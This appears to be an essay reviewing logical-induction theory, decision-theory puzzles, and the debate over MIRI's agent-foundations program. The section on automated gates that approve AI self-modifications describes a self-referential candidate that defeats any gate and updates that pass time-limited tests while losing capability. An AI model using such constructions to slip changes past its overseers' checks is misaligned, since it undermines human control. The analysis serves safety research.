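A logical inductor learns not to expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average, but that alone does not mean it trusts its later probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of a reasoner that assigns a claim 50% and expects to find out whether it is true. The reasoner also expects to drop its probability to 0% if the claim is true and raise it to 100% if the claim is false. Its expected later probability is 50%, the same as its current one, but it has good reason to ignore what it will later believe.

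Their self-trust theorem rules this out. Let "later" be any future day that the inductor can compute quickly enough, and let p be any threshold. As the inductor's thinking goes on, its probabilities come to satisfy

P(φ is true, and I will later give φ more than p) ≳ p × P(I will later give φ more than p),

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing". Suppose the inductor sees a 20% chance that it will one day be more than 95% sure of φ. It must then give at least about 19% to the chance that this happens and φ is true. This is a probabilistic version of "if I prove it, it is true", the statement that a consistent proof system can't make about itself in general. The threshold p is again a gradual one.

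This is real progress on the Löbian obstacle, since the later self may know far more than the present one. But the theorem doesn't provide several things a designer needs before handing over control. It describes long-run behavior and guarantees nothing about the day of the handover. It covers the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a successor with a different design. It also concerns only beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs could still pursue the wrong goal.

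*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory of logical inductors sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can work out, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. An engineer who wants to know that a successor can't find a way around a restriction would need such an upper limit.

Christiano and colleagues thought that heuristic estimators might escape Löb's theorem too. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate when given a proof that a good argument for a large value exists, even without the argument itself. They saw no obvious barrier to this, but they could not investigate it properly without a working estimator.

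### Beliefs about actions never taken

Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected payoff according to a logical inductor can also end up taking the $5 every time.

The cause is a bet that is never tested. A trader in the inductor's market might start with most of the money and bet each day that the agent will get $5 if it takes the 5, and $0 if it takes the 10. The agent then expects $0 from the 10, so it takes the 5. The bet about the 5 is accurate, and the market cancels the bet about the 10 because its condition turned out to be false. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A logical inductor corrects a price because traders can profit from the mistake, and no trader can profit from a mistake about an action that the agent never takes.

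The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Garrabrant considered an agent that takes any action whose probability it currently puts below a small threshold, such as 1%. It soon learns what the 10 is worth and takes it about 99% of the time. One drawback is that an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes explore something disastrous.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Suppose it scores one point per dollar, plus a bonus of up to 100 points in proportion to the probability that the inductor gives, in advance, to the agent taking the $5. An agent that nearly always took the $5 would score about 104. But the bonus is already fixed when the agent chooses, so every exploration shows that the $10 is worth five points more. The agent learns to take the $10 and scores about 11. An exploring agent will likewise learn to defect against a program that tries to imitate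 it, because the program can't predict the agent's occasional exploratory defections and so doesn't punish them.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrated the same fault with a job interview. A candidate for a security guard job faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. Exploration would make stealing look profitable, because a single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject a candidate who stole habitually.

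### Acting on a plan made in advance

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, deals with many of these cases. An agent that follows it does whatever it would have committed to before it learned anything, rather than choosing the best action given what it now knows.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrated this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she sees a low card, showing it brings her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one, which averages 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. The better plan requires her to keep a low card hidden even when showing it would save her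 money.

To find this plan, Alice needs a view of the game from before she saw the card. An ordinary Bayesian agent can use its prior, which covers every possibility. A reasoner with limited computing power has no such prior. Its early beliefs may be absurd, and they leave out possibilities it hasn't thought of yet. Garrabrant's second obstacle is that a logical inductor has no prior to go back to. If the secret is a digit of pi instead of a card, the agent would have to consult an earlier version of itself that couldn't compute the digit but could already reason well about everything else.

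More recent work on embedded agents avoids the difficulty by assuming unlimited reasoning through a reflective oracle. One example is the 2025 design in which an agent predicts its own actions together with everyone else's. This work leaves open what an agent with limited computing power should do.

### Learning which advice keeps its promises

Oesterheld and colleagues gave up on estimating the value of actions that the agent doesn't take. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

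- on average, in the long run, its estimates are not higher than the rewards it gets;
- if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the total shortfall between promise and reward grows without limit.

The second condition means that the agent may keep rejecting an attractive promise only if it has evidence against it. In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises $10. An agent that otherwise always took the 5 would have to test this advice repeatedly, and each test would pay the promised $10. The agent must therefore stop rejecting the hypothesis by raising its own estimate to $10. Since it may not overestimate, it then has to take the 10 nearly every time. Under this condition, a spurious proof or a cancelled bet can't keep a bad estimate in place.

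Another example is a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. If the agent faces this kind of choice repeatedly and can't predict the digits, it learns to take the 0.6, without any theory of what it would have received from the digits.

To show that such agents can exist, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides the agent's action and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but has a total that grows without limit, so that none is permanently excluded. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

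The same reasoning applies to exact copies. When two identical agents with identical experiences play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each always gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so they learn to cooperate. These agents also learn to leave the small sum in Newcomb's problem. Two agents that are not copies might learn to cooperate always, or only half the time. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that almost any pattern is possible as long as each player averages more than the 1 point it could guarantee by defecting. This is still better than several standard learning methods, which always end in defection.

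The approach has a drawback that matters for safety. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises the maximum reward for an action that in fact yields nothing, while a safe option yields 0.5. Under the paper's example allowances, the bad hypothesis would win fewer than 30 of the first million rounds. That is acceptable if each failure loses half a point, but not if the action wrecks a power station. The theory has no way to mark an action as too dangerous to try, and all its guarantees concern the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote that no theory could tell people in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and they left it to later research to determine whether their own theory could improve real systems.

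### Programs that approve code and successors

Demski and Garrabrant used the $10 problem to show that nobody understands how to evaluate an action in even the simplest case, though they did not expect intelligent machines to have trouble taking the $10. The dispute about copies and the search for an updateless theory remain just as theoretical. But the difficulty of checking another program closely resembles one in systems that people already run.

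In many current systems, an AI agent proposes a change to its own code, prompt or weights, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects the change. The gate may be a set of tests, a reward model or a second language model acting as reviewer. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else.

No gate that decides whether to replace a program with a new version can accept every improvement and reject everything else if the programs may run for any length of time. Suppose a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current version prints 0. A candidate replacement runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate is no better than the current version. If the gate rejects it,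 the gate has turned down an improvement. Even a gate that makes random choices can't keep its chance of error to a third or less on every candidate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the problem candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

A time limit removes this particular problem. If the gate runs each candidate for at most a minute, a full check takes more than a minute. A candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time, so it scores 0 and the gate correctly rejects it. Most test suites already have such limits.

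The gate is then reliable only about what happens within the time limit. In an example based on one of Moser and colleagues' proofs, a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but each takes longer than the limit, so its measured score is 0. An update lets the program solve one task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another at all. The measured score rises to 1, and the gate accepts the update. After five such updates, the measured score is 5, but the program can solve only five of the ten tasks, however long it runs. This loss involves no cheating and no program that refers to itself. Moser and colleagues recommended periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

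A gate can also require a proof that the new version is better, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself. If its proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets Löb's theorem as preventing a system from fully certifying its successor, so it settles for approximate trust over a limited period. It treats this as a limit on self-improvement, not a proof that self-improvement is impossible.

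These results are about the worst case. Moser and colleagues did not claim that any existing system is broken, and their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person. The theorems also don't rule out a gate that is right about 99% of the changes it actually receives. Such a gate would need a good estimate of how likely each change is to be an improvement, including effects that no practical test would reveal, and this is a problem of logical uncertainty. For candidates that do the opposite of whatever the gate predicts, a logical inductor's probability would settle near the gate's threshold for acceptance, much as it does for sentences about its own prices. A gate could send changes with probabilities near the threshold to a human reviewer. But no one can run a logical inductor at this scale, so today's gates rely on tests and on the judgement of other models.

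## Is a formal foundation necessary for reliable AI?

MIRI argued for years that the kind of tests now used to approve changes to AI systems could never be enough for a system whose failure would be catastrophic. It argued that the designers of such a system would need a theory of good reasoning, including reasoning under logical uncertainty. AI companies have since built very capable systems without such a theory, but whether this counts against MIRI's argument depends on what the theory was for.

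### MIRI's argument

If an engineer tests a system on n random cases and sees no failures, a standard statistical rule gives her 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, she can claim a rate below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a billion, she needs about three billion tests, and all of them must resemble the cases the system will handle later.

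Soares and Fallenstein doubted that tests would resemble real use closely enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified a signal from nearby computers. The circuit worked in the laboratory but would have failed in a room without computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves.

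Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers need to know exactly what problem a system should solve and exactly why that particular system will solve it. Researchers can start defining the problem at any time, but explaining why the system will solve it has to wait until the system exists.

Every practical system uses heuristics, or shortcuts. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, argued that a heuristic probably won't work if it approximates a method that wouldn't work. A year earlier, in *MIRI’s Approach*, he had proposed testing whether a problem is ready for heuristics by asking whether programmers could solve it with a computer the size of Jupiter. If they couldn't, they are probably missing some basic concept and should look for it first.

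Soares thought all of AI could be seen as a problem of logical uncertainty. An agent must find an action that leads to a good outcome, although it can't fully compute the function that takes its next action and returns how good the world will be. He expected any advanced system to reason under logical uncertainty, and he wanted its designers to understand how it did so. He had no specific disaster in mind that a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent.

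The premise about testing seems right for rare failures and unfamiliar situations. The premise about heuristics is weaker, because people often justify a method by its record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. But a record is good evidence only for cases like those in it, so an ideal is most needed where testing is least informative.

### Did theory make chess programs possible?

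Chess was MIRI's main example of an ideal that came before practice. *MIRI's Approach* placed Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, 46 years after Shannon's 1950 paper on perfect play.

The theory did contribute to that success. Deep Blue searched part of Shannon's tree and passed values back up it much as he had described. Programmers could also prove that some shortcuts were safe. Suppose White already has a move worth 0.3, and a second move allows a reply that leaves White with only 0.1. The program can stop examining the second move, because White will prefer the first whatever the other replies are worth. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, always finds a move as good as the one a complete search to the same depth would choose. Programmers needed the complete search as a standard to state and prove that guarantee.

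Other shortcuts had no such guarantee. Deep Blue had to stop searching long before the end of most games and estimate the value of the positions it had reached. Its designers tuned those estimates with expert advice and trial games, not with Shannon's theory. AlphaGo Zero's network later played Go well without searching, although it had learned from games that a tree search produced.

The ideal also helped people find faults. Fluri and colleagues' consistency tests relied on every position having a true value, but did not require understanding Leela's network. This is a more modest benefit of theory than MIRI claimed, because checking a program against the ideal exposes some errors without showing that the rest of the program is sound.

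The analogy also fits logical uncertainty less well than it fits chess. Shannon's paper outlined a practical program as well as a perfect one, and programmers had working versions within about a decade. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm for logical uncertainty that is comparable to Shannon's perfect player, in that a large enough computer could run it. Ten years later, the closest thing to a practical language model based on the algorithm's idea of traders comes from one unreviewed preprint. That may be too short a trial, but so far the theory has had little effect on practice.

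Soares also compared the missing theory to probability theory. He wrote that researchers could have gone far with neural networks without probability theory, but they would have lacked the tools to see where their algorithms fail, such as a way to check for prior probabilities of zero.

In the LessWrong comments on *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Jacob Cannell objected that AI is more like computer graphics, where engineers find approximations by intuition and compare them by experiment. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their collections of special rules, before Pearl's Bayesian networks replaced a whole class of them. Cannell answered that Bayesian networks had replaced those rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing them almost everywhere.

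In his reply about expert systems, Soares also imagined asking a future programmer how an AI system builds its model of the world. He strongly expected her to explain an algorithm step by step, rather than say it was "just a big neural net" she had trained for a long time. In 2026, the second answer is much closer to the truth. But the programmer would still use probability theory every day, since developers train language models by adjusting the probabilities the models assign to the next token.

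### The 2016 review and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 before deciding on a grant. With help from four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, it looked at five recent results, four of them about logical uncertainty. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

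Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It called its view of the research's relevance tentative, partly because so few people were qualified to judge it. Soares agreed that the two half-solutions the reviewers had read, one for logical relations and one for frequencies, weren't compelling on their own. He thought their value lay in the difficulty of combining them, which had led to logical induction. No outside reviewer assessed that result, because MIRI had not yet published it. The next year, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

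One adviser's more basic objection was that MIRI's theorems described what a reasoner would do eventually. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably now. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it is well calibrated, but inductive coherence allows a system to be certain of a claim it hasn't proved, as long as further computation would correct the mistake.

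The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning. Q-learning is a common way to train a system from rewards. It repeatedly picks the highest of several estimated values, so it overestimates them for the same reason that the winning plan disappoints in the optimizer's curse. Double Q-learning removes much of this bias by using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. Soares agreed that such work was useful but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. This is a good reason for MIRI to work on something else, but it doesn't address the objection about long-run guarantees, which also applies to logical induction.

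Soares also tried to identify where the two sides differed. Both expected that people would, by default, build smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He thought such a system would be much harder to align with human interests than the advisers did. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. That hope has so far failed, since the leading systems are neural networks, but the disagreement about alignment remains open.

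### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for the review. In 2017 he published his own assessment of MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent designs", which covers logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors. He gave a 20% chance that a mature version of this work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they had little other safety research to draw on. He gave about a 10% chance that it would be very helpful once other research was taken into account.

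His main reason was that he knew of no one who had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction came closest to such descriptions, but neither seemed to have been useful in this way. He also worried that a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive.

Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used, and he offered the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes as better precedents. His reply may explain AIXI's lack of influence, but it doesn't address the worry about approximation. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor in the long run. The language models in the recent preprint were trained against only a few fixed kinds of bet and have no guarantee on new claims.

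Dewey preferred to train systems to reason from human examples and feedback, and to have them consult people when unsure. If ignorance of theory did cause unforeseen problems, he expected some to show up early, in weaker systems. Soares worried about small early decisions that become hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice still causes security flaws, although programmers have long known about the problem.

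Developers have largely taken the route Dewey favoured by training language models on human writing and feedback. But they also reward reasoning models for correct final answers, even if no person would approve of the reasoning behind those answers. And a system can consult people at the right moments only if it can detect when it is uncertain, which current models often do badly on problems they haven't solved. Dewey accepted that reliability might require a theory of logical uncertainty, though he thought this unlikely.

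### What the theory would have to do

Part of the dispute came from people defending different claims. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separated four arguments for MIRI's research and collected the objections to each.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insight into safety problems | It might speed up AI capabilities more than safety |
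| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, which help designers notice and fix faults | Other research also clarifies concepts, and a loose theory is too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | A way to build at least one AI system whose reasoning its designers understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for a precise theory, or the theory may not apply to practical systems |
| Prediction | A way to foresee roughly what any AI agent will do, however people built it | The same objections as for precise specification |

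Supporters of deconfusion compared AI designers to engineers trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. On this view, even an unfinished theory would help. The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support several further layers of theory and engineering. Demski, then at MIRI, expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Neither side had a finished theory of agents that would settle the matter.

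Rice and Manheim compared precise specification to the logical phrase "there exists", since one well-understood design is enough, and prediction to "for all", since it has to cover every design. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, though the independent researcher John Wentworth had. The distinction matters more now than in 2022 because developers have invested heavily in neural networks, and a theory of some other design would help them only if they were willing to switch.

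### What success without a theory shows

Someone who says that AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty may mean that people need one to build capable systems, to build reliable systems, to verify them, or only to understand them.

The record is strong evidence against the claim about capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the longest its tasks could measure reliably.

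Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI released the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, which consists of research-level problems. The best score at the time was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

Soares and Fallenstein had already acknowledged that people might build generally intelligent systems before understanding reliable reasoning, and warned that this would be dangerous. The success of neural networks therefore doesn't refute their central argument, but it counts against the Jupiter test as a guide to what programmers are ready to build.

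GPT-5.5 produced supposed proofs of far fewer false research statements than GPT-5.4 did, so developers can make systems much more reliable without a formal theory. But MIRI was concerned with systems that might have to work the first time. GPT-5.5 is far from that standard, since it still "proves" more than a quarter of false statements. Nobody has yet built a system that clearly meets the standard, with or without a formal theory.

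People can verify a mathematical result without a theory of logical uncertainty, because Lean can check the proof. They still need formal logic, which mathematicians had worked out before electronic computers existed. Lean checks only the proof, not the model that wrote it, so a user can't predict from a successful check what the model will do next. The capabilities AI systems have shown so far don't establish what kind of theory, if any, people would need to verify a whole system.

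Practical success without a formal theory is not evidence that we can understand AI without one. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years before anyone understood genes, but explaining inheritance still required genetics. Still, a theory of ideal reasoners might explain very little about how a particular neural network works.

### Lessons from cryptography and deep learning

In cryptography, a formal definition improved safety. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA cipher in 1977, before anyone had a precise definition of secure encryption. In its simplest form, RSA always encrypts the same message the same way under a given key. An eavesdropper who knows that a message is either "buy" or "sell" can encrypt both with the public key and see which result matches, without factoring the large number in the key.

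In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stronger definition of security for ciphers. Roughly, a cipher meets it if an efficient eavesdropper who sees a coded message can work out nothing that she couldn't have worked out without it. Simple RSA fails this definition, as does any other public-key cipher that uses no randomness. Goldwasser and Micali also built a cipher and proved that an efficient way to break it would give an efficient solution to a number theory problem that nobody knew how to solve quickly. The proof gave engineers reason to trust the cipher against attacks that no one had thought of. At the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* (November 3 to December 12, 2025), Goldwasser proposed using similar tools to build trust in machine learning, including ways to verify the output of language models.

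Cryptographic proofs have limits that would also apply to proofs about AI. They usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved, so cryptographers must rely on their judgement under logical uncertainty. The proofs also cover only what the definition of security includes. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long a device took to use them, because the mathematical definition did not include time. Cryptographers also had an easier task than AI researchers, because they could define what they wanted in a few lines and design a cipher to fit the proof, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of an aligned system.

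Deep learning shows that theory can lag behind practice and even be a poor guide to it. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose a network has a single weight x and its error is 5x². With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent moves x from 1 to −1.5, then to 2.25, and so on, growing in size each time. Under classical theory, the step size here should therefore be below 0.2. In large networks, however, practitioners discovered without the help of proofs that steps big enough to make the error go up and down often give better results. At the Sydney programme, the statistician Peter Bartlett reviewed proofs that explain this benefit in some simple cases.

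Deep learning shows that engineers can build powerful systems before they can explain them. So does RSA, which came before the definition of security. But people needed that definition to see exactly which attacks a cipher resists.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its current name in 2013 and made mathematical research its main work. In 2016 it added a second agenda based on machine learning, and from 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on new research with a larger engineering component. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee wrote, as a personal opinion, that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The employee thought the earlier work on agent foundations had been clearly worthwhile, and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

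MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. This judgement was about time and doesn't imply that MIRI had come to think a formal theory unnecessary. Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reported that MIRI had closed its agent foundations team as part of the change.

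The field then had no obvious institutional base. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one researcher wrote that a network set up for former MIRI staff had received relatively little funding, and that people were mostly applying for grants individually. Some work has continued. In 2026 Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, was recruiting mathematicians in Britain with a grant from ARIA, a government research agency.

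Researchers at the Sydney programme disagreed about what the field needs. Vanessa Kosoy argued in the abstract of her closing talk that alignment requires conceptual breakthroughs that meet strict mathematical and philosophical standards. Another participant wrote in notes on the programme that research on agent foundations had made steady but perhaps slow progress and had not yet produced practical safety methods. They still considered this research essential because engineering methods had not proved robust even for current models.

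The same notes questioned whether logical uncertainty is the main obstacle. A neuroscientist who recorded all of a person's brain activity but couldn't process it fast enough to predict the person's next word would have to rely on a few summary measurements. She would be in much the same position as someone whose instruments recorded only those measurements. People who study neural networks are in a similar position, since they can run a network on any input they choose but don't know which inputs it will receive. According to the notes, their uncertainty is technically logical but can be treated like ordinary scientific uncertainty.

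MIRI had assumed in its work on successors that a program would improve its own readable source code. According to the notes, a modern AI system would be more likely to train a new network as its successor, and would then face the same alignment problem as human developers. The participant also thought a fully general theory of logical uncertainty would be about as hard to find as solutions to the major open problems of computational complexity.

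This is a persuasive reason for designers to study networks by experiment before they have such a theory. It is less convincing for very rare failures, because running a network on one input shows only what it does on that input. The argument also concerns the designers' uncertainty about the system, not the system's uncertainty about its own work, such as which open problems it can solve.
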